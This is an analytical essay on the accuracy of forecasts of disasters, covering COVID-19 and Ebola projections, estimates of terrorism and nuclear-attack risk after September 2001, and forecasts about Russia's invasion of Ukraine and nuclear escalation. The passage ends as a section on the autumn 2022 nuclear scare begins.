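People thought the virus was about eleven times as deadly worldwide as it was, but expected only about a quarter of the deaths that occurred in Britain. The two answers are compatible because people underestimated the number of infections by a factor of 25.

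The public's two errors probably came from the news. Around 8 April, roughly 6% of people with confirmed cases worldwide had died, close to the public's answer of 50 in 1,000. Confirmed cases were a small fraction of infections, so anyone who relied on them would overestimate how deadly the virus was and underestimate how many people had it.

The official count passed the experts' forecast of 30,000 deaths on 6 May, so the forecast would have been too low even without the second wave that autumn. Recchia and colleagues cite a German survey from mid-March in which the public did even worse. Deaths passed the median forecast for the end of the year after 16 days. The British experts were volunteers from social media, mostly statisticians, modelers and clinicians, so their answers may not match those of the scientists who advised the government.

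McAndrew and Reich (2022) ran 13 weekly surveys of infectious disease modelers between February and May 2020 for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. In five of them, from 16 March to 4 May, they asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The combined median forecast ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, below the 336,802 deaths reported.

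In the first four surveys, these experts' forecasts of case numbers at the end of the same week were also too low, by 51% on average. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5%. The researchers had begun sending the experts their past results on 9 March, which may have helped, but testing was also expanding quickly, and growth slowed in April.

The American experts' underestimate is less serious than the British experts', because the Americans allowed for much worse outcomes. On 16 March, when the country had fewer than 100 deaths, their combined forecast put the probability of more than 250,000 deaths at about 45%. All five of their ranges for the final toll contained the actual number. Combining many experts' probabilities widens the range, whereas the British study found that most individual experts' ranges were too narrow.

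In late March, the federal government was using a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington that predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The model fitted a bell-shaped curve to deaths, which built in a fast decline after the peak. This kind of damping would have corrected the Ebola forecasts, but here it produced one of the worst underestimates of the pandemic.

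McAndrew and Reich also compared conditional forecasts with outcomes when the conditions roughly held. They asked the experts how many daily cases three states would have in three to five weeks, with and without looser restrictions. Under the scenario closer to what each state did, the forecasts were about 18% too low for Georgia, 23% too low for Texas and 5% too high for Washington. Three states are a small sample, but these errors don't suggest a tendency to exaggerate.

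### Near peaks and troughs

From mid-2020, researchers could check epidemic forecasts in bulk. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams in a common format, and a European hub did the same from March 2021. These forecasts covered only the next one to four weeks, so their scores are of little use for judging predictions of the eventual toll, but they do show how errors change over the course of a wave.

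*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million American case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Teams generally forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. In peak weeks, most teams still forecast too few, though several forecast too many. At the troughs, many expected the decline to continue. Only three of the 26 models allowed for changes in people's behavior during the forecast period.

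The European hub's combined forecast beat 83% of the individual models on cases and 91% on deaths, according to Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. Its case forecasts became less accurate at longer horizons, while its death forecasts remained about as accurate over all four weeks.

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) tracked the hub's British forecasts and those of human volunteers through the wave that peaked on 17 July 2021. Both sets of forecasts were too low at first, overshot the peak and were far too high for the next three weeks. They were slightly too low again when cases rose in the fourth week. People and models made the same mistakes at almost the same time, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from one method.

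In Australia, COVID-19 forecasts tended to shift from too low to too high before a peak. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, evaluated about 100,000 predictions they had made for the government. Predictions from two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low, while those from one week before to one week after were more often too high. In the first Omicron wave, their models put the peak about two weeks later than it occurred.

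Like economists' errors in recession years, these results depend on sorting by outcome. Lopez and colleagues sorted weeks by how fast the virus turned out to be spreading, and Moss and colleagues counted from peaks that they could identify only afterwards. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if every forecast had been as good as possible.

Other findings don't depend on sorting. No American team's 50% ranges contained the outcome more than 36% of the time, so the teams were overconfident in general. At the state level, only seven of 22 teams beat a baseline forecast of no change from the previous week. During the growth phases of the three largest waves, fewer than half of the 95% ranges contained the outcome. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread.

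England's official projections of hospital admissions during the Omicron period tended to be too high, even with all phases of the epidemic counted together. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* covers November 2021 to December 2022 and shows that every contributing model was too high far more often than too low. The overestimates were largest around peaks, while the underestimates at troughs were small. *Predicting COVID-19 and Respiratory Illness* reports that forecasts for the US military health system in the winter of 2022–23 were also usually too high. They overestimated the peak case rate by 44% to 457%, and most put the peak two to six weeks too late.

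This is the best evidence in epidemiology that forecasts tend to overstate, but all of it comes from the third and fourth years of a pandemic, or just before. By then vaccination and past infection had made waves shorter, so a method that extended the latest trend would overshoot more often. The English data cover only four waves, so they amount to about four independent observations.

Better information can correct an extrapolated trend in either direction. In June 2022, Australian case counts were falling and the models projected a further decline. Moss and colleagues then received genetic data from New South Wales showing that a new variant, BA.5, spread faster than the others. Their next forecasts predicted a rise in every state and territory, although total case counts showed no increase. Cases peaked across the country in July.

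### Experts in the field

In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) compared models with people fighting another Ebola outbreak, which killed more than 2,100 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020. The researchers interviewed 15 experts, most of them from the World Health Organization or the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Each month from November 2019 to March 2020, they asked them for the probability that a health district would have at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases in the following month. They also ran two models of how the virus moved between districts.

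The experts overrated the chance of at least 2 cases and underrated the chance of at least 20. Twelve of the 15 experts showed this pattern, while the models had no consistent bias. In December, the experts gave the district of Mandima a 72% chance of at least 2 cases, and it had none. For January, they gave the district of Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22.

The experts seem to have expected problems in many places but not a disaster in any. Munday and colleagues suggest that the experts were cautious about the virus spreading but confident that response teams could contain it quickly. There is little evidence on large outbreaks, because only two districts reached 20 cases in a month during the main survey. The study also began more than a year into the outbreak, when cases were declining, so it can't show how the same experts would have judged the first weeks.

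Forecasts from the start of the 2022 mpox outbreak in Britain were much closer to the outcome than those for Ebola or Covid-19. *The role of vaccination and public awareness in forecasts of Mpox incidence* describes a model fitted to data from late May or mid-June. Its median forecast for the peak was about 550 cases a week among gay, bisexual and other men who have sex with men. That was about 35% above the actual peak of 407, in the week of 11 July, though the forecast had a wide range. The researchers seem to have reconstructed these forecasts later from the data available at each date, which is a weaker test than publishing forecasts at the time.

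For the Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026, the published scenarios run to mid-January 2027, so nobody can yet compare their final totals with the outcome.

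## Were predictions of further terrorism after September 2001 too high?

Americans greatly overestimated their own chance of being hurt by terrorists in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Security experts gave high odds of a nuclear attack within a decade, and none came, but that is weak evidence that their odds were wrong. Warnings of rare attacks are harder to check than epidemic forecasts, which can be compared with the final death toll, because usually no attack occurs.

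### What Americans expected in November 2001

In *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) surveyed 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 between 10 and 29 November 2001, when the country was still worried about letters containing anthrax. Respondents estimated the probability that each of eight things would happen to them in the next 12 months, including being hurt in a terrorist attack.

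| Chance of being hurt in an attack | Within 100 miles of the World Trade Center | Farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 30.6% | 19.7% |
| Median answer | 30.7% | 10% |
| Share who answered exactly 50% | 43.6% | 19.9% |

No major attack struck the United States in the following year. Even in 2001, terrorists killed about 3,000 people in a population of 285 million, or 0.001%. In New York City the figure was 0.0375%, according to Phillips and Pohl. Counting the injured would make these figures a few times larger, but still far below 1%. For the years after 2001, the political scientist John Mueller estimated an American's annual chance of being killed by a terrorist at 1 in 110 million.

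Because these forecasts concern each person's own risk, one quiet year can refute them, which it normally can't do for a forecast of a rare event. If the average estimate, a 19.7% chance of being hurt within a year, had been right for the whole country, the expected number of Americans hurt would have been about 56 million. That would require either a near-certain attack that injured a fifth of the population or a one-in-five chance of an attack that injured everyone.

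Fischhoff and colleagues suspect that many people who answered exactly 50% meant "I don't know" or would rather not think about it. Without those answers, the averages are about 16% near the World Trade Center and 12% elsewhere, which is still thousands of times too high. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from how many people said 50%.

The crisis's share of the error is harder to determine. Nobody seems to have asked Americans the same question before September 2001, and people often give probabilities of 10% or more for unlikely events even in calm times, as investors did for a stock market crash. Every respondent had also just done an exercise designed to make them afraid, angry or sad. Fear raises such estimates and anger lowers them, though neither effect could explain an error this large.

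People who lived near the World Trade Center rated their own risk of terrorism higher than people farther away did, perhaps because they reasoned that terrorists would return to the same area rather than because they were alarmed. They didn't rate the average American's risk higher, they gave about the same odds as everyone else of catching flu or suffering other violent crime, and they reported no more fear, anger or sadness. Distance made a difference only among men, adults, white people and Republicans. The gap was widest among Republican men aged 38 to 47, who averaged 43.7% near the site and 13.9% farther away, but there were only 27 of them.

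### Misremembered forecasts

A year later the researchers contacted 869 of the same people, and 582 responded (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Evaluating the Success of Terror Risk Communications*, 2003). The respondents now thought attacks were less likely than they had in 2001. They also remembered their earlier forecasts as more optimistic than they had been (Medical News Today, *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11*, 2005). *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) reports that an intensive procedure for correcting this hindsight bias failed.

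Hindsight bias hides overestimates. Someone who put the chance of further terrorism at 30% in 2001 but remembers saying 10% will see little error to learn from. Researchers who ask afterwards what people had expected will therefore underestimate how alarmed people were, so only forecasts recorded at the time can be trusted.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, think a similar error affects memories of the time before the attacks. Between 2002 and 2004 they asked Harvard and Wharton students how their estimate of the risk had changed since before September 2001. More than half said it hadn't risen. The researchers believe many of these students had forgotten how low their earlier estimates were. If so, people revise their memories toward what they believe now, whether that means remembering less alarm or more. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser had no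 record of the students' earlier estimates. They acknowledge that some students may have thought new security measures had brought the risk back down, and that others may have ignored the news.

They also explain why a large increase in the estimated risk could have been right. Suppose a person starts with a 0.5% chance of a major attack in any given month but is unsure of that figure because there is little evidence. In their example, a quiet month lowers the estimate to about 0.47%, while an attack raises it to 5.2%. By the same formula, an attack raises the chance of at least one more over a full year from about 5% to about 40%. The starting figures are only illustrative, but a person who held them should have forecast 40% in the autumn of 2001, which would still have left a 60% chance of a quiet year.

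Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite insurance prices as evidence that the risk had risen. Before the attacks, Chicago's airports paid $125,000 for $750 million of cover. Afterwards they paid $6.9 million for $150 million, about 276 times as much per dollar insured. At that price an insurer would break even if an attack used up the whole cover once every 22 years. Insurers had money at stake, so their judgment is some evidence of the risk. But they had just suffered huge losses and may have overreacted too, so their prices can't prove that anyone else's alarm was justified.

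### Experts on nuclear attack

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, asked 132 specialists in weapons and national security to estimate the probability of four kinds of attack anywhere in the world. Eighty-five replied to his questionnaire (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*).

| Type of attack | Within 5 years: mean (median) | Within 10 years: mean (median) |
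|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

The specialists made these forecasts more than three years after the September attacks, rather than in the first weeks of a crisis. They also did not expect the danger to fade. A constant risk that adds up to 10% over five years adds up to 19% over ten, which is almost exactly their median ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack.

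No nuclear attack happened in the ten years after the survey. The chance of that was 70.8% if the average forecast of 29.2% was right, and 99% if a skeptic's forecast of 1% was right. The outcome therefore favors the skeptic's forecast by only 1.4 to 1. Someone who found the two forecasts equally believable in 2005 should have been about 58% confident in the skeptic's by 2015.

Bolder forecasts do much worse. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. Over ten years, that rate implies about an 89% chance of at least one explosion and an 11% chance of none, which is what happened. The evidence against this forecast is about 9 to 1. Four of Lugar's specialists said a nuclear attack within ten years was certain, and they were wrong. Without them, the specialists' average would have been about 25%.

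Lugar also estimated the chance of at least one of the four kinds of attack at up to 70% over ten years. He allowed for links between the risks, since a group able to mount one kind of attack might manage another. Even at 70%, there was a 30% chance of a decade without any of them, so that outcome would not be surprising. The question about chemical attacks is hard to score because insurgents in Iraq put chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths.

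The specialists also forecast how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and a count is easier to check than a single yes-or-no forecast. Their median forecast was two new nuclear-armed countries within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and no other country joined it in those twenty years. Of the 77 specialists who answered the ten-year question, only eight expected fewer than two, so about nine in ten guessed too high. If countries acquired weapons independently and the expected total was four, there would be about a 9% chance of one or none. Many specialists feared that one country's bomb would prompt its neighbors to build their own, and if acquisitions cluster in this way, a low total is less surprising. Even so, the count is better evidence of overestimation than the absence of a nuclear attack.

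### A collection of failed predictions

*Terror predictions* (Mueller, 2012) collects about 70 statements on terrorism made between 1974 and 2011. Mueller quotes the journalist Jane Mayer, who wrote that in the autumn of 2001 virtually the whole American intelligence community was certain that a second, more devastating wave of attacks was imminent. In November 2003, almost three-quarters of more than 200 senior business and government executives at one meeting thought a major strike on the United States was likely before the end of 2004. The columnist William Safire, the homeland security secretary Tom Ridge and many others warned of attacks that never came.

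Mueller's collection shows that false alarms were common among prominent people, but not how common, because he chose the entries. It is also a poor guide to how people forecast in the first weeks after the attacks, since only four entries date from 2001 and more than 50 date from 2002 to 2007.

Some of the predictions listed as failures came true. Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, recalled that President Clinton saw a 100% chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. In February 2010 the director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, agreed that an attempted attack within six months was certain, and that May a man tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square. Other entries are threats by Osama bin Laden, who was trying to frighten people rather than forecast.

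The polls in the collection are more useful, because the pollsters chose respondents without knowing their answers. In March and April 2006, the Center for American Progress asked 116 foreign policy experts how likely another attack on the scale of September 2001 was in the United States by the end of 2011. Of them, 41% thought it somewhat likely, 29% very likely and 9% certain. No attack close to that scale happened. The experts who were certain were wrong, and those who said "very likely" probably were too, but if "somewhat likely" means 55%, five years without such an attack would not be surprising. All 116 were forecasting the same event, so their answers amount to a single test.

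### Did prevention change the odds?

The political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known of these forecasts. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, he judged a nuclear terrorist attack in the next decade more likely than not if governments stayed on their current path. He then bet colleagues $51 against $49 that one would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. The bets applied whatever governments did, so they were an unconditional forecast.

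Allison (2018), in an article that shares the title of his book, *Nuclear Terrorism*, stands by the estimate. He compares the decade to one toss of a coin weighted 51 to 49, which he correctly says would land on the less likely side almost half the time. He adds that it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to prove him wrong, but five would be enough by the usual statistical standard. He remembers the forecast as being about an attack anywhere in the world, but the passage Mueller quotes from the book makes the bolder claim that there would be one "on America".

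Allison also argues that prevention may have improved the odds. American forces destroyed al-Qaeda's training camps and killed or captured most of its leaders. The number of countries holding material usable in nuclear weapons fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 in 2016. Ukraine had enough for 15 bombs in 2010 and had given it all up by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea and armed groups took over government buildings in the east.

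But Allison also lists developments that raised the risk, including North Korea's nuclear tests, Pakistan's new short-range nuclear weapons and the end of most American cooperation with Russia on nuclear security. He concludes that the failures match the successes, and gives a 51% or higher chance of an attack between 2015 and the end of 2024. If the odds were the same at the end of the first decade as at the start, prevention can't be the main reason that decade was quiet, and on his account the world was lucky. The second decade also passed without an attack. At odds of 51% a decade, the chance of two decades without an attack was 24%.

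It will take decades to tell from attacks alone whether prevention worked or the forecasts were too high, but evidence of the steps leading to an attack can help. If the risk were really 51% per decade, there should be stolen bomb material, would-be buyers and plots that police stop late. Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, warned in December 1991 that even if the collapsing Soviet Union kept control of 99% of its nuclear weapons, as many as 250 could go astray. Allison reports that 25 years later nobody had found a single loose one. Prevention deserves credit here, since the United States paid to help secure and dismantle those weapons. Even so, the absence of any known loss is a reason to lower estimates of how close terrorists have come to an attack.

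Estimates of how many terrorists were already in the country are a better test, because a warning can't change that number. In July 2002 the *Washington Times* reported an intelligence estimate of up to 5,000 people in the United States connected to al-Qaeda. Five years later the intelligence agencies wrote that they had discovered "only a handful" with ties to its senior leaders. The two categories differ, and some supporters may have escaped notice. But if the authorities had stopped thousands of operatives, there should have been thousands of arrests or expulsions. Mueller's collection includes both figures, which together are the clearest sign that officials overestimated the threat.

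The record of simple attacks also helps test the forecasts, because securing uranium does nothing to stop a gunman in a shopping mall. Allison notes that such targets are everywhere and that rifles are easy to buy, yet no terrorist attack in the United States killed more than 100 people in the 16 years after September 2001. He thinks that someone who had bet on this in 2001 could have got odds of 1,000 to 1. If most people really were that sure of another large attack, they were badly wrong, because they gave what happened a probability of only about one in a thousand. Better intelligence work explains some of the absence of large attacks, since it can stop simple plots as well as complex ones. Allison's own explanation is that terrorists mostly lacked organizational skill, which suggests that the forecasts were too high from the start.

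Forecasters could make this dispute easier to settle by giving two probabilities, one with the proposed precautions and one without. Allison came close in 2004, when he argued that feasible measures could cut the risk to nearly zero, but he never published odds that assumed the partial measures governments took.

### How fast the fear faded

If the alarm of 2001 was excessive, it should have faded as months passed without another attack, but some fading would also be reasonable. In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's example, the monthly risk is 5.2% just after an attack, falls to 3.3% after a year without another, and takes nearly 17 years to return to its level before the attack. A large drop in alarm in the first year therefore doesn't prove that people had panicked, but a complete return to normal within a year or two would suggest that they had either overreacted or forgotten.

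Surveys suggest that Americans' fear of terrorism faded only partly after September 2001. McArdle, Rosoff and John (2012), whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *The Psychological Effects of Terrorism*, used ten national polls with 8,070 respondents from September 2001 to September 2006. They found that heightened emotions, worries and precautions subsided and then leveled off, at different times for different questions. Other polls show hardly any fading over a decade. The Cato Institute reports that the share of Americans concerned about terrorism in their own community was, if anything, slightly higher in 2011 than in many earlier years.

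Failed attacks have a similar effect. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments in which people's estimates of the risk of a similar attack declined with time. Their sense of the risk of terrorism in general faded more slowly, and each new attempt revived it. That may be why the poll results conflict, since each new plot affects answers to questions about terrorism as a whole.

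Perceived risk fell partly because people came to think that the failed attack had been less close to succeeding. How close a past plot came doesn't change with time, so unless new facts emerged, this part of the decline was an error. But this doesn't show that the first estimates were too high, because people may have judged the danger well in the first weeks and underestimated it later.

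## How have forecasters judged war and nuclear escalation during a crisis?

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most specialists thought a full-scale invasion unlikely. In the first days of the war, forecasters thought Kyiv would probably fall within weeks, but it didn't. Only the second of these errors overstated the danger. Forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war that spring. Those estimates are much harder to score, because no nuclear weapon went off, and two careful estimates of the same risk differed by a factor of about 15.

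### Would Russia invade?

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in late 2021 and invaded on 24 February 2022. The table shows what forecasters, scholars and the public expected in the ten weeks before the invasion. The probabilities come from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), a page on a website where volunteers post forecasts and are scored for accuracy. The scholars' answers come from *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald et al., 2022), the American public's from YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2022), and the European public's from a poll reported by Euronews (2022).

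| Date | Who | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | Metaculus users | 35% chance of an invasion in 2022 |
| 16 December to 31 January | 378 US scholars of international relations | 56% expected Russia to use force against Ukraine within a year, 20% did not, 24% didn't know |
| 18 January | Metaculus users | 52% |
| 24 to 26 January | 1,000 Americans | 35% thought an invasion within two years very likely, 27% fairly likely |
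| Last ten days of January | 5,500 people in seven EU countries | Majorities in six of the seven expected an invasion in 2022 |
| 12 February | Metaculus users | 65% |
| 19 February | Metaculus users | 75% |
| 22 February | Metaculus users | 89% |

The poll figures are shares of people, so they can't be compared directly with the probabilities. If every scholar had put the risk at 60%, 100% of them would have answered yes.

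Hendrix and colleagues also asked the scholars a broader question, whether Russia would use force against Ukrainian troops or in parts of Ukraine where it wasn't already operating. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* pointed out that a small extra incursion would have counted.

Published expert opinion was much more skeptical about a full invasion. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a journal article, reviews forecasts by academics, think-tank analysts and former diplomats from late 2021 onward. The overwhelming majority thought one improbable, mostly because it would bring Russia heavy casualties, sanctions and isolation. They were right about these consequences but underestimated how much risk the Russian government would accept and how badly it would misjudge the war. The reviewers admit they made the same mistake.

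Scholars had been further off about an earlier Russian intervention. Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?* reports a poll of 905 scholars taken from 24 to 27 February 2014, just after Ukraine's government collapsed. In the poll, 14% expected Russian forces to intervene, but on 28 February those forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol in Crimea.

Metaculus users did better than the published experts, since they thought an invasion more likely than not five weeks before it came. But forecasters with better records seem to have been less alarmed. A commenter on a forum post, *Predicting a global catastrophe*, noted that when the site's plain forecast was above 50%, a version that gives more weight to users with good records was still below 50%. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, put the chance of an invasion at 36% on 14 February. The invasion alone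 doesn't show that any of these forecasts was wrong.

*U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022) reports that American intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky and other top officials publicly discounted the warnings until shortly before the war, partly to prevent panic and protect the economy. *Predicting a global catastrophe* also cites a poll taken three days before the invasion, in which only 35% of Ukrainians expected one. The post doesn't name the pollster, but the result would fit what Ukraine's leaders were telling the public.

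### How soon would Kyiv fall?

Forecasters became too pessimistic as soon as Russia invaded Ukraine. On the first day, Metaculus users put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), but Russian troops never took the city. By 28 February, when the blog published the post, the Metaculus estimate had fallen to 69%, and Manifold's estimate for a similar question was 54%.

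American officials had been just as pessimistic. Intelligence reports predicted that Kyiv would fall in a week or two at most, The Intercept (2022) reported. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, reportedly told Congress in early February that it could fall within 72 hours (Washington Examiner's *US officials concede errors on ‘will to fight’ in Afghanistan and Ukraine*). Expecting Kyiv to fall quickly, the United States secretly withdrew some of its intelligence personnel from Ukraine. Senator Angus King said that a better forecast would have allowed more help for the Ukrainians earlier. Merchant and Lee add that American warnings of chemical weapons and fears of a wave of cyberattacks had not come true by June.

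The Metaculus forecast for Kyiv then fell almost every day. It was 14% on 14 March (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 3/14/22*, 2022) and 2% a week later (*Mantic Monday 3/21/22*, 2022). The blog's author, Scott Alexander, found this suspicious, because if a stock fell every day for twenty days, somebody should have noticed the pattern by the tenth day. Perhaps forecasters were too slow to accept that the Russian advance had failed. But readers pointed out that a forecast with a deadline should fall anyway as time runs out.

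The approaching deadline accounts for roughly 21 of the 55 points that the forecast lost by 14 March. A 69% chance over the 32 days from 28 February to 1 April is equivalent to a steady risk of about 3.6% a day. That daily risk would add up to 48% over the 18 days left on 14 March, and to 33% with 11 days left. News from the front must account for the rest of the fall, but nobody can tell from a single series whether forecasters took in that news too slowly.

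Forecasters were slower to stop expecting a wider Ukrainian collapse. They put the chance that Russia would take at least three of six large cities by June at 71% on 28 February and still at 70% on 14 March. Russia took two of them, Kherson and Mariupol.

Beliefs about the relative strength of Russia and Ukraine seem to have produced the errors about both the invasion and Kyiv. People who thought Ukraine would be hard to conquer concluded that Russia wouldn't try, and people who expected an invasion tended to expect a quick victory. The military strategist Edward Luttwak argued repeatedly that Russia had too few troops, and inferred that Vladimir Putin was too sensible to attack. The political writer Richard Hanania put the chance of invasion at 65% on 2 February and 95% just before it came, but expected Ukraine's defenses to collapse as Afghanistan's had. Astral Codex Ten graded both men's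 predictions and found few pundits who had got both questions right. If beliefs about relative strength were behind the forecasts for Kyiv, alarm may have had little to do with them.

It is also unclear whether these forecasts leaned toward or away from catastrophe. The fall of Kyiv would have been catastrophic for Ukraine's government, but anyone who expected it within days also expected a short conventional war, and the fighting went on for years.

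### Nuclear estimates in March 2022

Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert on 27 February, three days into the war. Metaculus then recruited 13 of its most accurate users to forecast the nuclear risks for the rest of 2022 and published their median answers as of 24 March (Metaculus, 2022).

| Event before the end of 2022 | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia | 0.35% |
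| Russia detonates any nuclear weapon, including in a test | 11% |
| A Russian nuclear weapon kills someone outside Russia | 2% |
| A nuclear weapon explodes in Ukraine | 1% or less |
| Russia places nuclear weapons in Belarus | 35% |

A full-scale exchange meant that each side launched at least 100 warheads. The forecasters thought the risk of one was similar to the average annual risk during the Cold War, and that a false alarm or accident was the most likely cause. The site accepted no forecast below 1% on every other question, so someone who put a risk at 1 in 1,000 could not enter it.

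None of these events happened by the deadline, but that is weak evidence about the forecasts' accuracy. If the test and the Belarus deployment were independent, the forecasts implied a 58% chance that neither would happen.

Between 6 and 10 March, as people wondered whether to leave big cities, eight forecasters estimated the chance that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. Some belonged to Samotsvety, a team that had won two seasons of a forecasting competition on security and technology, and others came from outside it. Samotsvety published a combined estimate of 24 in a million, with a range from 7 to 61. For a person with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours of life, and the forecasters didn't recommend leaving.

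That range excludes the highest and lowest of the eight forecasts. Including them lowers the combined estimate to 3.1 in a million, because one forecaster gave a probability as low as 1 in 10 billion.

### A specialist's objection

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America, worked through the same chain of steps with his own numbers and estimated that the risk was at least ten times higher.

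| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, well-informed people haven't been able to leave | 25% | 70% |
| Share of those present who die | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of death from staying | 24 in a million | 370 in a million |

Scoblic based the first figure on a 5% chance of conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Together these give a 1.25% annual chance of nuclear war, compared with Samotsvety's 0.8%. Samotsvety had justified a low figure partly by citing new ways of defusing crises since the Cold War. Scoblic replied that one of its examples, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, dates from 1963, and that several treaties that made each side more predictable to the other had since collapsed.

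The widest gap concerns London. Samotsvety's 18% estimate implies that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would probably stop before it reached the city. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether a nuclear war could stay limited, and Scoblic thought the forecasters were far too confident on an open question. London is a political center, a category that Russian doctrine lists among its targets.

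Two of the forecasters, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, replied that Scoblic's lower odds of escape explained a threefold difference. Their forecast was meant for readers who would leave at early warning signs, before any nuclear weapon went off. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance, but doubted that many would leave and stay away for months.

On escalation, they argued that the answer to a complex question doesn't have to be near 50%. If a nuclear war could be a one-off accident, stay in Ukraine, stay in Europe or spread to cities like London, a forecaster with no further information should give each possibility 25%. Scoblic replied that anyone can lower the 25% for cities like London by splitting the contained outcomes more finely, for example into one battlefield, one region and the whole of Ukraine. He was right, so neither 18% nor 65% is based on much besides judgment.

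### The starting probability

Yagudin and Sempere also disputed the starting estimate. Luisa Rodriguez had collected published estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and their simple average was 0.38%. Samotsvety preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds and takes a root. This gave 0.13% for the same estimates.

The simple average and the geometric mean diverge when experts disagree widely. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%, the simple average is about 0.5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. Scoblic accepted that using the geometric mean would lower his estimate a bit. But he derived his 1.25% from the odds of a conventional war, so a change in Rodriguez's average wouldn't affect it directly.

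A forecast that starts from a normal year and adjusts upward depends heavily on the starting figure. Samotsvety's 0.8% a year is about six times its starting figure of 0.13%. The table changes only the starting figure and keeps that multiplier and all of the group's later steps.

| Yearly risk before the crisis | Where it comes from | Risk of death in London within a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | Published estimates, geometric mean | 24 in a million |
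| 0.38% | Published estimates, simple average | 70 in a million |
| 0.65% | Scoblic's adjustment for worse US-Russian relations | 120 in a million |
| 1.4% | Laplace's rule | 260 in a million |

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of something that has never happened as 1 divided by two more than the number of years so far. Sempere counted 69 years from 1953, which gives 1 in 71, then halved the result because he thinks the rule overestimates. All four starting points are defensible, and they give estimates that differ by up to a factor of eleven before accounting for Ukraine.

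The more likely a crisis was beforehand, the less it can raise the risk above its baseline. One reader thought the forecasters' estimates were 10 to 100 times too low. Yagudin replied that if the month was 100 times as dangerous as normal, a situation like this one must have had less than a 1% chance of arising, since otherwise such crises alone would add up to more than the normal risk. He thought a serious worsening in Ukraine had been more than 10% likely, which would cap the multiplier at about ten. With a baseline of 0.13% a year, the cap is 1.3%, just above both Samotsvety's figure and Scoblic's, and with a baseline of 0.38% it is 3.8%. The argument is a version of the revision test, applied before the outcome is known.

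The group also offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 that there would be no nuclear exchange within the month. In such a bet, the person who doubts the catastrophe pays first and is repaid with interest if it doesn't happen. The reader wouldn't defend the hundredfold figure at those odds but still thought a tenfold figure was reasonable.

Another reader made a more damaging point about the doubts of one of the eight forecasters, who had put the chance that the group's estimate was at least ten times too low at about 25%, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Taken literally, these probabilities raise the average risk to nearly eight times the published figure. The forecaster then lowered them to about 10% and 0.5%, which would still roughly double the published figure. When the estimated risk is this small, most of the expected danger comes from the chance that the estimate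 is far too low.

### The second scare

Forecasts of nuclear use rose again in the autumn, seven months into the war, after Russia had annexed more Ukrainian territory and begun to lose ground. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a paper on AI timelines that considers war as a possible cause of delay, collected several of these forecasts. The last column expresses each as a constant monthly risk.

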